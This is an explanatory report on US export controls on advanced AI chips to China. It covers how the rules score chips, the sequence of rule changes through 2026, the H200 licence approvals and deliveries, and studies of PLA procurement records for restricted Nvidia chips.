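# How AI chip export controls affect China's access to advanced technology and military AI

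## What the rules restrict and what they are meant to achieve

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Most of the chips in dispute come from the American company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. A company needs a BIS licence to send a restricted chip to China. For most of the period BIS has reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to agree. BIS also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, which matters because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of Nvidia's chips.

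American officials want to keep these chips from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and to slow the development of China's most capable AI. A policy can serve one aim well and the other badly, so whether the controls work depends on which aim is being assessed.

### What an AI chip does

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters, adds up the products and passes the totals to the next layer of the model, which repeats the process. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the core of this work as multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because they contain thousands of small units that operate at once. In 2017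 Nvidia added specialised units called tensor cores. Each first-generation tensor core could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one tick of the chip's clock.

Training repeats this calculation and adds a correction. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the software compares the prediction with the real word. The software then works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Running a finished model requires only the prediction step, repeated one word at a time.

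How well a chip does either job depends on how fast it reads memory as well as how fast it calculates. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read essentially all of it from memory to produce one more word for one user. Nvidia's H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, so the reading takes about 15 thousandths of a second. The arithmetic, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes about 0.07 thousandths, so the processor is idle nearly all the time. Operators can reduce this idle time by serving many users from each read, but memory speed usually remains the limit. The gap between processing speed and memory speed is also growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory speed took more than three years to double.

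The speed of the links between chips also matters. The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, and training one on a single chip would take centuries. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step. If the links are slow, even fast processors sit idle while they wait for data.

### How the rules score a chip

American rules rank chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). In its October 2023 rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau gives the formula as

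TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Manufacturers' published speeds already include that doubling, so in practice one multiplies the published figure by the bit length. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

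The formula includes bit length because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying trillions of operations a second by bit length gives 4,992 in both cases. When the products differ, BIS uses the highest. It disregards the speeds, about twice as high, that manufacturers advertise for grids in which half the numbers are zero.

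| Chip | Peak operations per second | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion at 16 bits | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 600 |
| H20 | 296 trillion at 8 bits | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its TPP is less than half the A100's and about a seventh of the H200's, but its memory is twice as fast as the A100's and not much slower than the H200's. In the 70-gigabyte example, it would need about 17.5 thousandths of a second per word, against the H200's 15. The H20 is therefore poor for training a large model but quite good for running one, and TPP reflects only its weakness in training. TPP is also a theoretical peak that real workloads don't reach.

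Del Sozzo and colleagues give Nvidia's B300 the highest score in their data, 3.54 times the H200's and 23.6 times the H20's.

### The rules since 2022

Before 2022 Washington mostly used end-user controls, which restrict named buyers, against China. Organisations on BIS's Entity List may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the chip rules, tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on that list. Four of them had been involved with supercomputers that BIS believed played a part in nuclear explosive activities.

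People often confuse the Entity List with the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, also called the 1260H list after the section of the law that requires it. A company on the Pentagon's list is barred from Pentagon contracts, but the listing does not by itself stop anyone from selling it chips. The Pentagon added Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, in January 2025.

The October 2022 rules introduced a country-wide control, which covered every buyer in China whatever its business. Part of the reason is military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve military development. BIS argued that this policy makes it harder to tell which goods are for military use. BIS was referring to American help for Chinese chip factories, but the argument applies at least as well to finished AI chips, which can run in any data centre.

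The 2022 test covered a chip only if it met two conditions together: a score equivalent to 4,800 TPP or more, and links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 met both, as did its successor, the H100. So Nvidia made Chinese versions, the A800 and H800, with slower links. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the chips inside basically identical to the restricted ones. (Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters to scientific simulation far more than to AI.)

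That route stayed open for about a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, according to a National Law Review summary, and added a second measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie says BIS wanted to stop buyers from using a larger number of small chips to match the performance of one restricted chip. If Nvidia had cut the H200's processor into four, for example, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800. But each quarter would have the same density as the whole 814-square-millimetre processor, about 19, and the 2023 rule requires a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

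Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. A lower band of restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Neither measure covered memory, so Nvidia gave the chip high-quality memory. Officials did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, when they told Nvidia that it needed a licence for that chip and for any other with equal memory or link speed. They reversed this decision within months.

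| Date | What changed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips at about the A100's level or above need a licence for any buyer in China | To hinder military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance |
| October 2023 | BIS replaces the link-speed test, which ends A800 and H800 sales, and covers Chinese-headquartered companies abroad | To close workarounds and limit diversion, the movement of chips to buyers or places not permitted |
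| January 2025 | The "AI diffusion rule" sets up licensing for advanced chips worldwide | To keep advanced AI from hostile users while supplying countries and firms that accept security conditions |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | Officials cite the risk of its use in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Industry and allied governments had protested |
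| July 2025 | Officials tell Nvidia that they will license H20 sales | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cites a trade deal and the value of keeping Chinese developers on American chips |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review | To strengthen the American technology industry "under controlled conditions" |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence wherever they are | Exporters had asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied |
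| November 2026 | Chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies need a licence | To stop companies from getting by remote access what they may not import |

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the 2023 requirement based on a buyer's headquarters, and the same firm's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* covers the diffusion rule. That rule moved the headquarters requirement into a new part of the regulations, which BIS then declined to enforce, so some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied. BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did.

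Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the November rule, describes the four years as a progressive expansion of controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That description fits the number of transactions covered better than the power of the chips on offer. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would allow H200 sales in exchange for a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule, carried this out by opening conditional case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. By the measure Del Sozzo and colleagues use, the gap between the best American chip and the best one open to China fell from 23.6 times to 3.54, the same gap that the original 2022 limits would have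 left. The memory limit did, however, close the loophole that the H20 had exposed.

### Two aims, and how to tell whether they are met

BIS stated the military aim from the start. In 2022 it wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to improve electronic warfare and radar, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objected to the surveillance of Chinese citizens, a human-rights concern separate from the two aims. A year later BIS added that advanced AI models trained on these chips can themselves improve the design and use of weapons. If so, there is a military reason to hold back the models no matter who trains them.

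By November 2026 BIS had centred a rule on that added step. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS aims to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips because such models could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social-media users see next. That exemption makes sense if the worry is what the computing power produces. A purely military control would have no obvious need for it, since the customers are companies either way.

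Officials also weigh a commercial interest against both aims. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes President Trump's case for the H200 policy, which was about jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. These are reasons to allow sales, but they don't show whether the remaining restrictions achieve their purpose.

The controls would achieve their military aim if PLA units, their research institutes and their suppliers got no restricted chips, or got fewer and worse chips, late, and at prices that made them drop or shrink projects. The plainest evidence of failure would be restricted chips in military hands, as shown by a delivery record, an inspected server, or a military research paper that names the hardware behind its results. Purchasing documents are weaker evidence. A purchase notice, which is a published request for bids, shows only what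 somebody wanted. An award notice is better because it names the supplier that won the contract, but the supplier may still have failed to deliver. An absence of such documents proves little, because the PLA can stop publishing them.

Some military tasks, such as running a trained model to sort radar signals, may need dozens or hundreds of chips rather than tens of thousands. If some chips get past the controls, a number too small to matter to China's AI industry could therefore meet much of the PLA's demand. The PLA can also benefit without having any restricted chips itself, by using a model that a civilian company trained on them. One could reasonably argue that the controls would then have achieved their narrow aim of denying the PLA chips but failed in their larger purpose.

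Whether the controls slow China's most capable AI depends on how much computing power Chinese developers have in total and how much they would have had without the controls, so a few smuggled servers matter very little. The controls succeed in this aim if a shortage of computing power makes Chinese models arrive later, perform worse or serve fewer people. A strong Chinese model does not by itself prove that the controls have failed, because the proper comparison is with the model that the same developer would have built with unrestricted access, which nobody can observe. The available evidence is indirect. Developers may blame delays on a lack of chips or ration their customers' use, and restricted chips may sell in China at a large premium. The gap between Chinese and American models on the same tests may also grow or shrink, but a shrinking gap is ambiguous, because more efficient training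 methods or imitation of American models could narrow it while the shortage continued. The evidence of failure would be convincing if the gap closed, developers reported no shortage, and Chinese chipmakers supplied comparable chips in comparable numbers.

Supporters and critics of the controls often disagree, without saying so, about whether the goal is a permanent lead or a lead during the particular few years when AI systems first become decisive in war or research. Counting chips won't settle that disagreement. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any performance gap due to the controls will last long. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. The analogy has limits, because a mechanic who had worked in an English mill could carry much of the design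 abroad in his head, and nobody can do that with a modern chip factory. Even if they are right, a delay of a few years could be enough for a lead during that period, though not for a permanent one.

A policy can advance one of the two aims while working against the other. Selling large numbers of H200s to carefully checked internet companies might keep nearly all of the chips from the PLA while adding a great deal to China's capacity to train models. Tight limits on the total, combined with a small smuggling trade, could restrain that capacity but let some chips reach the PLA.

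### Three purposes a purchase can serve

Buyers may want the chips for commercial use, for military use, or to learn from and copy the technology. Commercial use means running a company's own services, training models to sell, or renting out computing power. It tends to require large numbers of chips, replaced every few years. Military use covers anything the PLA or its suppliers do with the chips, from simulating weapons to sorting intelligence. Someone who wants to copy a chip needs only a few samples to take apart, measure, and compare with rival designs.

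Studying a sample chip is of limited help in copying it. The layout and packaging are visible under a microscope, but most of the skill lies in manufacturing, and the finished chip reveals little of that. China has also had samples for years. The H800, which Nvidia legally sold there until 2023, contains essentially the same processor as the H100, and the H200 is that processor with better memory. Licensing the H200 therefore reveals rather little that was still secret, so the case against selling it has to rest mostly on the computing power it provides.

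Officials can't simply approve commercial orders and refuse the others, because one order can serve several purposes. Suppose a Chinese internet company buys 10,000 H200s to recommend products to shoppers. At night, when fewer people are shopping, it rents the idle chips to outside customers, including a university laboratory with a navy contract. The next year it uses half of the chips to train a language model and publishes the model, which a PLA institute downloads. When a few cards fail, an engineer passes them to a friend at a chip designer. The purchase has now served all three purposes, although the company truthfully described it as commercial and no chip ever entered a military building.

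Chips can be moved from one use to another because the matrix multiplication that ranks products for an online shop is the same operation that trains a model to read satellite photographs. A trained model is also a file, so it can be copied and used away from the chips that produced it. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 control covers later changes in use as well as the original sale, so its drafters evidently saw this problem. A licence application records what a buyer intends when it applies. The chips' location, their number and the list of people who can log in to them will often be better evidence of their purpose.

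## Who applies for licences, and why they want the chips

The applicants are the American chip companies Nvidia and AMD, its smaller rival. Each application names the Chinese firm that would receive the chips, so the numbers in the files reflect what the sellers hoped to sell as well as what Chinese firms wanted to buy. The government normally keeps these files confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of the applications that followed President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales. The committee called this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export-control law in its accompanying press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026).

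### How a chip qualifies under the January 2026 rule

The H200 is well below both limits the January 2026 rule sets for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's competing MI325X has a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second and a TPP of about 20,900, so close to the TPP limit that officials probably set it with that chip in mind. To qualify, a chip must also have been available to American customers when the rule came out. That makes it harder for Nvidia to design a new chip just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

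A chip that passes these tests still needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out what has to happen before one reaches a Chinese data centre:

1. The exporter tells BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers. It certifies that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
2. It shows that the total computing power of the chips it sends to China will be at most half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same model of chip.
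3. It confirms that the chips are not for a military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no military user or Entity List organisation will receive them or log in to them remotely.
4. It obtains from the Chinese buyer a description of the data centre's physical security and of how the buyer checks its own customers. It also hands BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran.
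5. BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant the licence.
6. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter said.

The laboratory tests the chips but does not vet the buyer. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing. On the day the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on advanced chips that pass through the country to foreign customers. Baker McKenzie links the duty to the testing requirement, and together they give the government the 25% share that Trump had announced in December. Chips that go to China from any other country remain under a presumption of denial. The same presumption applies to transfers inside China, so a buyer there cannot lawfully resell its H200s to another Chinese company without a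 new licence.

Most of the information about the customer comes from people who want the sale to go through. The exporter gets the list of remote users from the buyer, and BIS promises only to confirm the "relevant elements" of what it receives.

Buyers that rent out computing power, as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all do, face a stricter condition. The exporter has to verify that they won't pass models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from training a model on licensed H200s and publishing it for anyone to download, which is how it has released many of its Qwen models. But outsiders can't easily tell which chips a company used to train a particular model, and the condition doesn't apply to companies that don't rent out computing power.

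### What BIS approved

The records that a House committee released include a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), companies had asked since December 2025 to send 3,444,160 H200 and MI325X chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 25.5%, across 21 applications. The committee highlighted four buyers on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

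| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals | When the Pentagon listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% | June 2026 |
| The four together | 272,000 | 30.9% | |

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine, and BYD makes electric cars. The Pentagon added both, along with Alibaba, to its 1260H list on 8 June 2026, four weeks after the summary. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts 17 new parent companies and 48 new subsidiaries in that update. Firms now on the list account for 31% of the approved chips, but only Tencent, with 17%, was on it when BIS decided.

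Licensing officials must have had some warning of the later listings, though, because the Pentagon had published an expanded list in February. It quickly withdrew that list without explanation, according to the sanctions-research firm Kharon. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg story, notes that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were all on the withdrawn list. The approvals also did not break the January rule, which does not mention the Pentagon's list.

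People disagree about whether BIS was strict. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told CNBC that approving about one chip in four did not sound like a willy-nilly process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said BIS seemed to have applied little scrutiny. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes both men.

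The approval rate doesn't show whether buyers work with the PLA. A seller that expects rationing has reason to request more chips than it needs, and some applications may still have been awaiting a decision in May. The rule's supply conditions also limited what BIS could approve. To export all 3.44 million chips within the one-half limit, Nvidia and AMD would first have had to ship about 6.9 million of the same models to American customers. The 879,868 approved chips require only about 1.76 million. Some of the gap between requests and approvals may therefore come from this limit, which applies whether or not a buyer works with the PLA.

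Officials appear to have limited each buyer to the same maximum number of chips. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* relayed a Reuters report in May that each buyer could have up to 75,000. Alibaba got that number, although ServerNews says the sellers had requested 950,000 for it. Tencent got 150,000, twice the limit, perhaps because the figure includes its subsidiaries. ServerNews also says that BIS met Tencent's request in full, but this seems inconsistent with Nvidia's application of 19 December 2025 to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. Nvidia may have replaced that application with a smaller one.

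A common ceiling limits how much computing power any one company gains, but it does much less to separate safe buyers from risky ones. The risk ratings in the files didn't help with that either, because the committee says every application rated the risk of diversion as "low". Several applications named intermediaries that the committee suspects of being fronts for smugglers. One was Maginfra, a Beijing server company whose offices the *New York Times* found empty and which didn't answer CNBC's questions. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said it would be a tremendous concern if BIS had approved sales to such firms. BIS had apparently approved sales to Maginfra. Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report in July that Maginfra and the telecoms company ZTE had both received American approval to buy H200s.

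### From approval to delivery

A licence permits a sale but doesn't oblige anyone to buy or ship anything. In the records the committee released, BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped".

Deliveries started late and stayed small. On 24 February 2026 the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told the House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May about ten Chinese firms had American clearance but no chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed Beijing's efforts to protect its own chipmakers. In July Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had testified that shipments had begun but were "very few". The first sizeable deliveries to named companies came to light in August. TechRepublic's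 *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, put them at roughly 10,000 chips each for Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. By November Reuters had found about 10,000 at each of several large internet companies, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

The 31% for military-listed buyers is a share of approvals, and their share of deliveries could be higher or lower. Much of the commentary on the records skips this distinction. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters it was astonishing that over 30% of the AI chips sent to China had been shipped to Chinese military companies. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters story, includes both his remark and a warning that nobody knew how many chips had arrived. Of the 20,000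 chips in the August report, half went to Tencent and half to ByteDance, which the committee did not name among the military-listed buyers.

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough check on the number of chips delivered. In the quarter it reported in November, Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of H200s and related chips to China, or 2.2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. ServerNews puts the share for the previous quarter at 1%. Assuming a price of $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would correspond to roughly 70,000 to 95,000 chips. That is many more than Kessler's "very few", as one would expect several months later, but only about a tenth of what BIS had approved.

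### Why companies want these chips

A company that runs an AI service earns money from the answers it sells, and better chips lower the cost of each answer. Calculation speed matters most when the model reads a request, because it can process all the words at once, which keeps the processor busy. If a customer asks a model with 70 billion parameters to summarise a 10,000-word file, reading the file takes 1,400 trillion operations, at two operations per parameter for each word. At their theoretical peak speeds, an H200 would need about 0.7 seconds and an H20 about 4.7. An AI agent that reads long files all day would have that delay with every file.

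Memory also affects the cost. The H200 holds 141 gigabytes, against 96 in the original H20. After loading a 70-gigabyte model, the H200 has 71 gigabytes left and the H20 has 26. This space holds a running record of each conversation. If each record takes up two gigabytes, the H200 can serve 35 people at once and the H20 only 13. The H200 therefore serves nearly three times as many users each time it reads the model, so its owner spends less on each user.

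Software ties many developers to Nvidia. They program its chips through CUDA, a collection of programming tools and ready-made routines that Nvidia has been building since 2007. The routines handle tasks such as multiplying matrices and passing data between chips, and Nvidia tunes them for each new generation. A company with years of CUDA code can run it on an H200 with few changes. To move to Ascend processors from the Chinese company Huawei, its engineers have to replace Nvidia's routines with Huawei's and rewrite their own. Then they have to check that training still works, because small differences in how two chips round numbers can build up over a long run.

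Moving software from CUDA to other chips takes considerable work, but companies can do it. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, for training and everyday use on Ascend chips. Once a company has done this work, it has less reason to pay extra for Nvidia's products. CUDA is therefore a better explanation of current demand than of what Chinese firms will want in five years.

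They also can't get enough domestic chips. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* estimates that Chinese factories could make enough high-speed memory in 2026 for only 275,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips, and that 5% to 20% of the Ascend processors they produce work properly. It puts the figure at 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which TSMC makes. Introl sells data-centre services and has no special access to Huawei's factories, so these numbers are uncertain. But even if the memory estimate were too low by half, Nvidia and AMD would have asked to sell China more than five times as many chips as Huawei could supply, and the H200 is a stronger chip. The 950,000 they requested for Alibaba alone is more than three times Introl's estimate for Ascend chips.

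The companies' own statements partly support this. In November, ServerNews paraphrased Tencent as expecting the new American limits on rented computing power to set everyone back while helping China's chip industry. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have said the supply of Chinese processors would grow during 2026, according to Blockport, and Alibaba says it is mass-producing its own. A firm in that position could want many H200s this year and few later.

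Their current demand is harder to estimate. Parameter, a minor financial site, reported in January that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, more than Nvidia had in stock. But *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard the same month, cited one source who said customers were not turning Beijing's approvals into purchase orders, because the conditions were too restrictive. The reported orders were probably expressions of interest that firms could drop at no cost.

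Prices are better evidence, since a buyer who pays extra gives something up. Early in 2026, when Chinese customs officers were holding up H200 imports, resellers reported enquiries about smuggled chips at roughly 50% above the official price, according to Particle.news' *U.S.-Approved Nvidia H200 Shipments Stall at China’s Border*. This premium suggests that buyers wanted more chips at the official price than they could get, and that some valued an H200 at about 50% more than Nvidia was charging. But the enquiries may not have led to sales, and part of the premium would compensate the seller for the risk of prison or confiscation. If the official price left out the 25% American duty, and Nvidia passed the duty on in full, a smuggled chip would cost only about 20% more than a legal one.

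Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, cites a markup of $2.8 million to explain why buyers take risks to get round restrictions. This markup is far more than a single chip costs, so it presumably applies to a system containing many chips.

A premium measures how badly the marginal buyer wants a chip, but it is weak evidence of how many buyers there are or who they are. A 50% surcharge would be painful for an internet company that needs 50,000 chips, while a military laboratory that needs 50 might hardly notice it.

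### Whether a civilian buyer means a civilian use

None of these motives is military. The simplest explanation for the licence records is that internet companies want the chips for internet services, and this is probably true of most of the chips. Tencent runs WeChat and one of the world's largest games businesses, and it could use 150,000 H200s without any outside customers. BYD needs computing power to train driver-assistance software. A front company for the PLA would not need to order this many chips.

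Even a very small share of such a purchase could meet a military need. If the four listed companies received all 272,000 chips and gave 1% of the computing time to military customers, those customers would have the equivalent of 2,720 H200s. That is far more than a task like sorting radar signals is likely to take, and the companies could still truthfully say that 99% of their work was civilian.

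It would be just as hasty to infer military use from the Pentagon's list, which doesn't show what Tencent does with a particular server. NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* attributes the listing of such firms to Washington's growing wariness of military-civil fusion, which is a good reason to look closely at Tencent's customers. China and several of the listed firms reject the label, according to The Online Citizen's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to Chinese military firms list* (2026), and Fortune (2026) notes that Tencent has been seeking removal from the list.

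Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, went further than the Pentagon. He told the House committee in January that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). He made this forecast before any of the chips had arrived, and the licence records published since then don't show whether it was right.

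A licence record shows the declared buyer, the intermediaries the exporter planned to use, how many chips BIS allowed and roughly when. If a licensed H200 were later found in a weapons laboratory, investigators would know where to start. But the record can't show who is using the chip now. Even the list of remote users includes only the customers the buyer expected when the exporter applied, and a cloud company gains new customers every day.

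The files also leave out military buyers, because exporters have to certify that no military user will receive the chips. Nvidia would never name a PLA institute in an application, so the files would list the same civilian names whether the PLA was getting thousands of chips or none. Evidence of what the PLA wants has to come from its own purchasing documents.

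## What Chinese military purchase records show

The PLA does much of its routine purchasing in public. Its units post requests for bids on an official website, the PLA Procurement Network, and universities and state-owned defence firms use similar sites. Several research groups have collected thousands of these documents and searched them for mentions of American chips. They agree that military units and institutes kept requesting Nvidia chips after the United States restricted them. The documents are much weaker evidence of what the units received.

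### From a notice to a chip count

Researchers first copy the notices in bulk, since a site can take them down at any time. They then work out who is buying. A notice may name a military academy, give only a unit's number, or omit the buyer's name. The Wire China, a news magazine, treats a concealed name as a likely sign of a sensitive state organisation, which is a reasonable but uncertain inference.

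Searching purchase records for "A100" can miss orders for the chip. Some buyers list a chip's memory and speed without naming it, and others include it in a much larger order. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a 2.56 million yuan ($354,000) construction contract, awarded by a signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing in late 2022, that also required four Nvidia workstations. A researcher who looked only at computer contracts would have missed them. Searching for "Nvidia" can also turn up purchases of unrestricted chips, because the country-wide control has never covered the company's weaker products.

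Chinese procurement records include purchase notices, which announce an intention to buy, and award notices, which name the winning supplier. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) has examples of both. In July 2024, the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, announced that it intended to buy servers with four H100s. In January 2025 it announced plans for a server with eight, and specified "genuine licensed products". Neither announcement named a seller. Tsinghua University had named a Beijing company in June 2024 as the winner of a contract for H100 cards. Burgiss concludes that Chinese institutions, including military ones, have procured these chips "as if no rules existed", but of these three notices, only Tsinghua's shows that a buyer had even found a supplier.

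Researchers then look up the supplier in China's company registers to see who owns it, which can reveal links that its name doesn't show. The Wire China found that Xiamen Yuanchou, a young server company that Nvidia lists as a partner, registered with phone numbers that subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur also use. It also found that at least 22 inventors on Yuanchou's patent applications share names with inventors at another Inspur subsidiary. Inspur has been on the Entity List since 2023.

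However, a supplier's connection to Nvidia is weak evidence that any particular sale included Nvidia products. The magazine compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 Chinese partners with a database of public contracts and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that Washington has blacklisted for military ties. But the partners also sell other goods. One of them, Shandong Yiran, had won contracts with a naval aviation university and an unnamed military unit, and told the magazine that neither involved Nvidia products.

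### What the counts found

The earliest of these studies, *Silicon Twist*, describes the market before the chip controls. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published it in 2022. Its researchers searched 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. Their definition of an AI chip was broader than the one later studies used, and included field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after buying them.

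American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 chips, and CSET found no public order for a high-end Chinese AI chip. The suppliers probably hadn't broken any export rule, because CSET judged that none of the chips was likely to have needed a licence, and none of the seven Chinese vendors appeared on an American list of restricted buyers. The researchers doubted that controls on named buyers could keep such chips from the PLA, because a blacklisted vendor is easy to replace. They suggested controls based on a chip's features but warned against a full embargo. BIS adopted performance limits that October.

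C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents in August 2024 for a *New York Times* investigation. It identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since the controls began. Some were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, and others were large universities or research laboratories. The number of buyers does not show how many chips they bought.

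The largest study of the PLA itself is from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (June 2026) announced an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government purchase records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records name a chip model. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA, and 374 companies took part in the transactions.

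| Chip | Records that name it | When BIS closed ordinary sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | October 2023 |

The A100 appears most often, in 177 records, but some of these probably date from before the controls, when a Chinese buyer that was not on an American list could order the chip freely for more than two years. According to WireScreen, all 70 records for the A800 date from the period of about twelve months when it could legally be sold to China, although a buyer on the Entity List would have needed a licence even then. The 58 records that name the H100 are easier to interpret. Nvidia began shipping the H100 at about the time the controls took effect, so practically all of these records must concern a chip that was never on ordinary sale in China.

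C4ADS published another, much narrower count in July 2026. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and reports that universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 a chip. In September, C4ADS (2026) said its findings were almost certainly an understatement because it had counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

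Most of these buyers have some link to the government or the defence industry, but it can be slight. Shanghai Maritime University requested two A800s and ten gaming cards to control container terminals remotely. C4ADS included it because the university has supplied a ship-design institute that a state-owned defence manufacturer ultimately owns. The request appears in a table of procurements, although it had not yet led to an award. Another entry, for a medical AI platform at Peking University, gives the quantity only as one lot of networking equipment, storage and a server.

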